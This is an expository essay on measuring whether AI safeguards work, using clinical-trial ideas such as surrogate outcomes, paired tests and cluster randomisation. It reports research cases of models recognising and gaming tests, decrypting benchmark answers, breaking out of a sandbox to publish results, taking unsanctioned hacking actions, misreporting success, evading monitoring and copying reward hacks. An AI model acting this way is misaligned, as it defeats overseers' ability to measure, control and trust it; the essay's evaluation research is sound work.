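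Researchers can also make a model fail more often and then adjust the estimated failure rate to compensate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer made 1,000 times more likely counted as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

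Angell and colleagues also found that small tests can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An automatic judge scored the answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. But only 17.9% of requests produced a flagged answer from the best of the five models, so the judge's mistakes probably don't explain most of the 74%.

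Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead divide a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those a very long answer, and one in ten of those an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is one in 1,000. At each step, they search for new prompts similar to those that have produced the most extreme answers so far. As few as 200 evaluations were enough, but they tested for excessive length and repetition, using prompts from an artificial distribution. They therefore warn against treating their estimates as rates in real use. The estimates could still help to compare two safeguards on the same prompts.

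Developers could also reach 70 cases by pooling their results. Five companies with 15 cases each would have enough to detect a halving, if they tested the same procedures and defined the harm in the same way. Each company would have to randomise its own projects and compare them with each other before the results were combined, or differences between companies would confound the comparison. The main obstacle is probably secrecy. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that industry had collected little evidence on whether its safety practices worked, and they wanted ways to counter the commercial incentives to keep such evidence private.

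Before releasing a model, developers can use real conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes having the new model write the next reply in conversations that users had with an older one. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They also found that a public collection of chats gave less accurate but still useful forecasts. Outsiders could use such a collection to test several companies' models on the same conversations. OpenAI's method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a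 one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

For rarer behaviour, researchers have to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability, however small, that each test query produces the harmful behaviour. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. For example, the worst of 100 queries might have a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, which is a chance of about 1 in 60.

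Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest-risk queries in the test. The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the test and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. The second assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or users start doing new things with it, and the researchers studied neither case.

When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single most dangerous query, across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error for that query was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by a very large margin. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and forecasting for a service that handles billions of queries would mean extrapolating much further from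 a test of that size. A developer can use these forecasts to see that a harm is likely to appear after release, but with errors of a factor of ten, it cannot tell whether an expensive safeguard has halved the risk.

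## Can a more frequent outcome stand in for the rare harm?

Researchers who can't collect 70 cases of a rare harm often count something more common, such as attacks that get past a filter. This is a surrogate outcome, a more frequent or earlier measurement that they use in place of the harm. A trial can then use hundreds of test attacks per group instead of tens of millions of conversations. The smaller trial is useful only if the safeguard that stops more test attacks also prevents more harm. Halsted's operation did well on one surrogate, local recurrence, without a visible gain in survival.

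### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate. Applied to a safeguard, they are roughly these:

- The safeguard changes the surrogate.
- The safeguard changes the rate of real harm.
- The surrogate predicts real harm.
- The surrogate captures the safeguard's whole effect on harm.

The fourth condition is the demanding one. It means that once someone knows the value of the surrogate, knowing which safeguard was in place adds nothing to the prediction:

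$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{surrogate}, \text{safeguard}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{surrogate})$$

A correlation between the surrogate and the harm satisfies only the third condition. Suppose a service faces 1,000 attacks a month, 950 from amateurs who could never carry out what they ask about and 50 from experts who could.

| Safeguard | Amateurs who succeed | Experts who succeed | Attack success rate | Experts' share of successes |
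|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 190 of 950 | 25 of 50 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Costly filter | 19 of 950 | 25 of 50 | 4.4% | 57% |

The costly filter cuts the attack success rate by about 80% but prevents no harm. Successful attacks still predict harm here, because nobody can misuse a blocked answer. The fourth condition fails because a successful attack is almost five times as likely to come from an expert under the costly filter as under the simple one.

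Checking the fourth condition requires data on real harm, which the researchers lacked in the first place. Medical researchers have had more opportunity to check it, because patient deaths are common enough to measure.

### Extra heartbeats and monitored births

In the 1980s doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs reduced the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and continued only with those in whom a drug eliminated at least 80% of the extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo, so everyone in the drug group had already improved on the surrogate outcome, the number of extra beats.

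In 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo (3.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2.5 to 7.2 extra deaths per hundred patients. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they probably also set off fatal rhythms in some damaged hearts, an effect that counting extra beats could not reveal.

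Electronic fetal monitoring is a closer parallel to AI safeguards, because it is a costly form of monitoring with a simpler alternative. A machine records the baby's heart rate continuously during labour, whereas in the simpler method a midwife listens at intervals. A 2017 Cochrane review combined 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with continuous monitoring.

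| Outcome | Number in the pooled trials | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures in the newborn | 32,386 | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.80) |
| Death around birth | 33,513 | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.23) |
| Cerebral palsy | 13,252 | 1.75 (0.84 to 3.63) |
| Caesarean section | 18,861 | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.07) |

The machine halved seizures in newborns, which is a real benefit, and seizures are a warning of brain damage. But the trials found no reduction in cerebral palsy, the lasting disability that doctors hoped to prevent, and the confidence interval is hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than 16%. Judging the machine by seizures alone would therefore overstate its effect on cerebral palsy. The interval for deaths is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit. Women had about 60% more caesareans with the machine.

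The results of the largest trial, in Dublin, may explain why fewer seizures did not mean less cerebral palsy. In the continuous group, 12 babies had seizures, compared with 27 in the other group, but 12 and 10 children respectively had cerebral palsy at the age of four. Only 6 of those 22 children had had seizures as newborns, so most of the cerebral palsy would still have occurred even with a method that prevented every seizure.

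### What AI developers count instead of harm

Developers and outside testers rely mainly on four surrogates for the harm that an AI safeguard is meant to prevent.

| Surrogate | What testers count | Assumed link to real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Deliberate attacks that obtain a forbidden answer or action | Real attackers resemble the testers and give up when blocked |
| Refusal rate | Dangerous requests that the model declines | People can't get equivalent help elsewhere |
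| Benchmark score | Correct or acceptable answers on a fixed set of tasks | A higher score reflects safer behaviour, which carries over to other tasks |
| Misbehaviour in staged scenarios | Cheating, deception or rule-breaking in an invented situation | The model would do the same in a real one |

Most of the evidence on attacks is about how hard they are. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of advanced models. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in minutes for one generation of models and in several hours for the next. The time needed rose roughly 40-fold, but every system remained vulnerable. A few hours of work would deter a casual user but would hardly deter someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. Once one person publishes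 a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating that work.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-teaming usually ends as soon as the model produces harmful content, so the testers don't learn whether anyone could act on that content, or how much the same person could have done with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring people's performance with the model and dividing it by their performance without it.

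This gap matters at least as much for refusal rates. A model can refuse every request for dangerous information without preventing any harm if the information is easy to find online. A developer can also raise the refusal rate by blocking harmless requests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its safeguard classifiers will block some benign uses for the sake of a wider safety margin. A refusal rate therefore needs to be reported with the share of harmless requests refused.

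There is some evidence on an earlier link, between a model's answers in tests and its answers in real use. OpenAI has long tested its models on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether these tests could predict if each type of forbidden content would become more or less common after a release. Among the types whose frequency changed by at least half, the tests were right in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as a coin toss would be, while regenerating replies in real conversations was right in 12 of 13. Thirteen cases are few, and neither result measures harm outside the conversation, but a surrogate that can't predict the model's own answers is unlikely to predict what people do with them.

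Benchmark scores have a different weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research showing that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety ("safetywashing"). A high score may not reflect ability either. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models have been using such loopholes more often, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

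Staged scenarios come closest to the behaviour developers fear, but specialists disagree about what these scenarios prove. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and list the value of this evidence among the experts' unresolved disagreements.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ranked models by how often they misbehaved when answering real people's prompts from a public collection. They compared this with a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages scenarios involving deception and other serious misconduct. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order. But most of the public conversations were short and ordinary, and some contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may measure general quality, such as how often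 a model makes things up. If so, the agreement is no evidence that Petri predicts rare and serious misconduct.

Staged tests also miss some behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. It was told to post some results only to the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published them on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour, probably because earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them.

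### When the model recognises the test

A tumour grows the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but an AI model may behave differently in a test because it can often recognise that it may be being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to close to American levels within months.

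Conventional tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real use, judging each record separately. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of the records from real use. It seemed to recognise most of the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

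A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where recognising the test did change its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

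Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It makes the two groups alike, but if every session in both groups is a test, the trial compares the safeguards on a model that treats its sessions as tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real sessions with a simple safeguard and 5% with a costly one. If it treats 96% of the trial's sessions as tests and behaves perfectly in those, researchers will record rates of about 0.4% and 0.2%. They would need about 11,700 sessions per group to detect that difference, compared with 433 for rates of 10% and 5%. With a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point, the simple safeguard would probably pass, although in real use it would allow five more incidents per hundred sessions than the costly one.

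Awareness of being tested can also make one safety measure look better than another. Suppose that in real use the model misbehaves in 10% of sessions under either a costly review procedure or a simple filter. In the trial, the reviewers' approval messages make an already artificial task look more like a test, so the model suspects a test in 90% of sessions with review and 40% with the filter. If it misbehaves in 2% of the sessions where it suspects a test and 10% of the others, the recorded rates will be 2.8% with review and 6.8% with the filter. Review will seem to prevent more than half of the misbehaviour that occurs with the filter, and a larger trial would make researchers more confident of this false difference.

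Something similar happens with real models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34%, a difference of 23 points. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour changed the rates to 53% and 7%, a difference of 46 points. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and its author calls it very tentative. But if the two models had been the two groups in a trial of safety training, that line would have doubled the training's apparent benefit.

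Safety training may make a model better at recognising tests. A talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that had grown stronger during alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended. Several of these patterns were connected with fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed some of them, the model said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Some of the improvement seen after training may therefore occur only in tests. A trial that used staged scenarios to compare costly training with a simple filter could overstate the training's benefit.

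Researchers cannot assume that test results are a lower limit on misbehaviour, because awareness of being tested does not always make models look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially. A false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. Two groups could therefore be equally aware of a test and still behave differently because they had different ideas of its purpose.

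A model can also behave dangerously while suspecting a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. That is sensible when deciding whether a model is dangerous, but it doesn't show which of two safeguards would work better in real use.

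### Checking surrogates against real use

One remedy is to make the test so similar to real use that the model rarely identifies it as a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 regenerate replies in real conversations and then classify the results in the same way, it labelled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same as for real use. This is harder for agents, because an untested model can't safely send commands to live systems, so another model has to imitate those systems' responses. At first, a judge comparing a real run with an imitation chose the imitation as the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original records, the code and examples of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

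Realistic tests still need checking against what happens after release. Across 60 forecasts, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour, on a logarithmic scale. But a forecaster can score well on this measure just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common and which are rare, because some are hundreds of times more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming the same rates as the previous model worked about as well overall as Williams and colleagues' method. Their method did better mainly where rates had changed substantially, with smaller errors in 8 of 11 cases.

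A developer could validate a staged test by taking, say, ten past changes to its safeguards and comparing each one's effect on the test with its effect on misbehaviour in real use. If the changes that helped most in the test also helped most in real use, the test would be a reasonable basis for choosing the next safeguard. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it built new tests from incidents in which its long-running model had misbehaved. It found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use. However, it introduced new monitoring in the same period and did not report a controlled comparison that could separate the effect of the monitoring from that of the changes to the models.

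Sheahan and Carroll found a correlation of 0.65 between misbehaviour on the public prompts and in real use, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents than for the rest. Outsiders may soon know more about how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating, because in November 2026 the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside the company studying them (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

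Incident records would be the best check on surrogates if there were enough incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases of a model gaining unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems, a rate of one in 120 million. But three of the four came from about 141,000 security tests in which the model might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. The second rate is more useful for judging a safeguard on such tests, because most of the other transcripts offered little opportunity for this kind of harm. With either rate, four cases are far fewer than the 70 or so that a comparison needs.

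Less serious misbehaviour in real work is much easier to count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. A developer who randomly assigned two safeguards to real sessions could detect a halving of either rate with about 2,350 sessions per group. Since the work would be real, evaluation awareness would be a much smaller problem. Evading monitoring is only a surrogate for sabotage or escape, but it is a plausible step towards both.

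A surrogate that works for one kind of safeguard may fail for another. Counting the times a model is seen evading a monitor could be a fair way to compare two filters on the same model, since neither filter changes the model. It would be a poor way to compare a filter with a training method that teaches the model to avoid detection, because the count would fall as evasion became harder to see.

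## Does copying a model remove the need for random assignment?

An AI developer can often give a model the same input twice, once with each safeguard, whereas a surgeon can't perform a radical mastectomy and a total mastectomy on the same woman and see how long she lives after each. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) points out that researchers can make a model answer a question afresh as often as they like, but nobody can undo a medical treatment and try again.

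A paired test of this kind runs both safeguards on the same cases, so neither can get the easier ones. This removes confounding from differences between cases, even differences that nobody recorded, without random assignment. A paired version of Haagensen's comparison would have tested the New York and Detroit treatments in the same women.

### What pairing gains

In the earlier example with 1,000 projects per group, 60 projects had an incident in the filter group and 50 in the human review group, a difference too small to be statistically significant. If an automated monitor replaces the human reviewers, the developer can run the same 1,000 tasks once with the filter and once with the monitor. The totals below are the same as before.

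| | Incident with monitor | No incident with monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident with filter | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| No incident with filter | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only the 20 tasks on which the safeguards gave different results help to tell them apart. If $b$ tasks have an incident only with the filter and $c$ only with the monitor, the interval for the difference is

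$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 15$, $c = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives 1.0 ± 0.9 percentage points. The monitor's advantage is now statistically significant. An unpaired trial would need about 5,200 projects per group to be as precise.

Pairing helps here because the safeguards mostly fail on the same tasks. If their failures were unrelated, only about three tasks would have an incident under both, and the interval would be as wide as in the unpaired trial. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula, by which a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable sets of scores halves the variance. (His worked example says a third, which seems to be a slip.)

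A model may also answer the same question differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), two tests of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In Wang's example, two models that each solve about half of 164 programming problems must differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and 2 to 4 points in a paired one with averaging.

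Repeated answers don't make up for having too few questions, though, and closely related questions add less information than unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error. A useful check is to compare a model with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. If a test regularly shows a difference between a model and itself, it isn't reliable enough to compare two safeguards.

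### A trial of scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is probably the most thorough use of clinical trial methods on models so far. Gringras studied scaffolds, programs that wrap around a model and control how it works on a task, for example by splitting the task into parts. He ran six models on 2,617 items from four safety benchmarks, first directly and then through three scaffolds. After exclusions he had 60,112 scored evaluations.

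Gringras, who comes from medicine, publicly registered his hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. He also set an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, which made up 81% of the total, and an AI judge scored the rest after Gringras removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced them.

| Scaffold | Safe answers | Change from direct use, in points | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, ignoring pairing |
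|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct use) | 75.9% | | | |
| ReAct: model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 | −1.7 to 0.2 |
| Multi-agent: a second copy criticises the answer | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 | −1.8 to 0.1 |
| Map-reduce: copies answer sub-questions, then the model combines them | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 | −8.3 to −6.3 |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were both significantly worse than direct use but still counted as equivalent to it under Gringras's margin. Without pairing, neither difference would have been significant. Map-reduce caused about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 items.

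Some effects on individual tests and models were much larger than these averages. The multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on a test of social bias by 7.6 points and raised them on a test of truthfulness by 4.1. The sharpest contrast was in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Under map-reduce, the share of answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while for Meta's Llama 4 it rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Across the five models tested for sycophancy, the average changed by only 0.4 points. A developer who relied on that average could have made Opus much more sycophantic without knowing it. A randomised trial that pooled the models would have had the same problem.

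Gringras then investigated why map-reduce did so badly. Most items were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. When he put the options back, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss on the two benchmarks he checked, and the fifth recovered none. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore probably came from the test's format.

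He also gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Scores on the open-ended versions were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 higher for truthfulness and 19.6 higher for sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. An AI judge scored the open-ended answers and a program scored the others, so these gaps reflect both the format and the scoring method. Even so, most are larger than the differences a developer would hope to find between two good safeguards. If users ask open-ended questions, a fair paired test on multiple-choice items can precisely measure an effect that differs from the one those users would get.

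Pairing also can't correct scoring that treats the two sides differently. In a side experiment, Gringras's program for reading answer letters mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer. This affected the two scaffolds differently because one encouraged long replies and the other single letters. When he fixed the mistake, the gap between them fell from 48 points to 15. The gap between open-ended and multiple-choice scores for bias also changed between versions of the study. It was 16.2 points instead of 4.8 in the February version, according to Gringras's post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The open-ended score was 99.2% in both versions, so the whole change was in the multiple-choice score.

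Registering the study in advance made its failed predictions visible. Gringras had expected scaffolds to have no effect on truthfulness, for instance, but map-reduce lowered it by 19.3 points. The study covers bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and needless refusals, and does not show how scaffolds affect sabotage or assistance with weapons. But it shows that trial methods work on models, at a scale few medical trials could match.

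### Safeguards that come from training

A filter or monitor sits outside the model, so a developer can compare two of them on exact copies of the same model. But safety training changes the model itself, and repeating it with a different random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of training) produces a slightly different model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a small model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending only on the seed.

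The training run is therefore the unit that matters, as the patient is in a medical trial. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the developer trains one model by each method, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods is at least 8 points either side. A million more test questions won't narrow that interval, but five runs of each method would reduce it to roughly 4 points either side.

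Few researchers do this, because training is expensive. For this reason, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) relies on a single model for most of its results. *SHARD* (2026) samples new answers from its existing models because retraining every model from several seeds was unaffordable, and it acknowledges that resampling is no substitute for retraining.

A large effect can be clear from a few runs. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) compares a new safety training method with the standard one, using three runs of each. A measure of how much safety depended on the wording of the prompt template averaged 11.9 with the new method and 23.8 with the standard one, and the spread between runs was only 1 to 2.4. But detecting that a costly method is slightly better than a simpler one would take many more runs.

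The random seeds already introduce chance, so random assignment is unnecessary, provided the developer reports every run. A developer who trained five models by the costly method, kept the safest and compared it with a single model trained by the simpler method would bias the comparison, as Haagensen did by selecting his patients.

### When users and attackers respond

Recorded conversations don't show how people would react to a new safeguard. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that these reactions can reverse a result. In its example, two models draft emails for 100 users each. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds with 70% of difficult ones and the old model with only 30%. The new model is therefore at least as good on any fixed set of requests.

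The new model's drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to bring it harder tasks. Of the 90 users who continue with each model, 80 make a difficult request of the new model and 10 of the old one. The success rate in this second round is 72% for the new model and 83% for the old. A live trial that randomly assigned users would therefore favour the old model, even though the new one is better at difficult tasks and no worse at routine ones.

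In this case the paired test gives the more sensible answer, because nobody is worse off for attempting something harder. When the outcome is dangerous, a live trial is usually more sensible. If a safeguard makes people trust an AI agent with riskier work, that work may cause accidents that only a live trial would count.

Attackers can also reverse a replay's result by adapting to the filter. Suppose a developer replays 1,000 recorded attacks, and 100 get past a simple filter while 50 get past a costly one. In live use, every blocked attacker rewrites the request and tries once more. The simple filter gives a bare refusal, and 3% of the second attempts succeed. The costly filter explains what triggered it, which helps the attackers, and 10% succeed. In total, 127 attacks succeed against the simple filter and 145 against the costly one. To discover this before choosing a filter, the developer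 would have to assign live accounts to the two filters at random, or hire testers who can respond as attackers would.

### When agents copy one another

Both paired tests and ordinary randomised trials assume that what happens to one unit doesn't depend on which safeguard another unit has. This is plausible when every test is a separate request to a model that keeps no memory between requests, but much less plausible when agents read each other's work.

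*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating, but agents working alone still cheated 7% of the time.

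Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' work and varied only its contents. Adding one cheat marked as accepted raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. Luna's starting rate was high because the instructions prompted some cheating by saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The test was fair without random assignment because copying allowed the same model to face the same problems under each condition.

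Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record later cheated too, although the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours, so the experiments with planted records are better evidence of causation.

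The effect depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts when it could see an accepted cheat, though by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 3.6%. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

This kind of spread can badly distort a trial that assigns individual agents. Say 30% of agents cheat when a whole team has a simple filter, and 10% when a whole team has a costly monitor. If the developer gives the monitor to half of each team, the monitored agents will copy some cheats from their teammates, and the others will have fewer cheats to copy. The rates might then be 18% for the monitored agents and 22% for the others. The trial would show a benefit of 4 points, but the developer is choosing between monitoring everyone and monitoring no one, a difference of 20 points. To measure that difference, the developer has to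 assign whole teams to the monitor or the filter.

The price is a much smaller effective sample. If $N$ agents work in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical), the trial contains about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. Leaving out the agents whose behaviour Vaid had fixed, his 12 networks had 191 members each, or 2,292 in all. With a $\rho$ of 0.1, they would be worth only about 115 independent agents. Cheating reached 34% in networks with randomly arranged links and 26% in networks with tight clusters. An analyst who treated every agent as independent would probably have called this difference significant, but Vaid says that his design had little power to detect it.

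In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) also count each group as one observation. After copies of a model discussed a budget for 30 rounds, their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had not interacted. But copies that put the same amount of effort into thinking alone shifted about three-quarters as far, so conversation may not have been the main cause. The stronger reason for counting each group as one observation is that its members share a history.

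### Where chance is still needed

Developers can copy a simulated team as easily as a single model. They can start two identical teams on the same problem, give each a different safeguard, and repeat this many times. They need random assignment when the comparison includes something they cannot copy, such as a live customer, an attacker or a working team of people and agents.

| Comparison | Fair method | What counts as one case |
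|---|---|---|
| Two filters on recorded conversations | Paired test | A conversation, or a user if each has several |
| Two training methods | Several runs of each, all reported | A training run |
| Two safeguards on simulated agent teams | Paired test of whole teams | One run of a team |
| Two filters facing live users or attackers | Random assignment | An account, or a group of accounts that share methods |
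| Two safeguards on agents that share real work | Random assignment of whole teams | A team |
| Two procedures carried out by people | Usually random assignment, since people remember | A reviewer, team or site |

Randomisation also has a smaller role in paired tests. Drawing the conversations at random from real use keeps the developer from choosing convenient ones, and running the two safeguards in random order protects the comparison against changes during the test. In one such case, Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because the service he was using had supplied a different Gemini model from the one he was testing.

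A paired test is much cheaper than a live trial and exposes no one to the weaker safeguard, so it makes sense to run it first. Li shows that the test's ranking will hold in live use if the difference between the two options is large enough compared with how far users might change their requests and how much the new option's performance varies between requests. If a costly filter stops ten times as many replayed attacks as a cheap one, attackers would have to adapt a great deal to reverse the result. But even a small change in their behaviour could cancel an advantage of only a few per cent, in which case the developer needs a live trial before paying for the costly filter.

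## What have comparisons of costly and simpler AI safeguards found?

In most published comparisons, the simpler AI safeguard did about as well as the costly one. But few of the tests were large enough to rule out a worthwhile difference, and none of those described below randomly assigned live users or attackers.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses safeguard classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company greatly reduced the computation they need. The older system had one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. Its first version increased computation by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Testers found ways past the system, so the company built an "exchange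 classifier" that reads each answer together with the message that prompted it. This used 50% more computation than the older system because a larger model had to read every answer.

The researchers then cut the cost by using two stages. A cheap detector screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a dearer classifier. If the cheap detector costs $c_1$ per exchange, the dearer one costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of exchanges is passed on, the average cost is

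$$c_1 + f c_2$$

In the first version, the cheaper detector cost about a third as much to run as the more expensive classifier and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. The total was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of using the more expensive classifier on every exchange.

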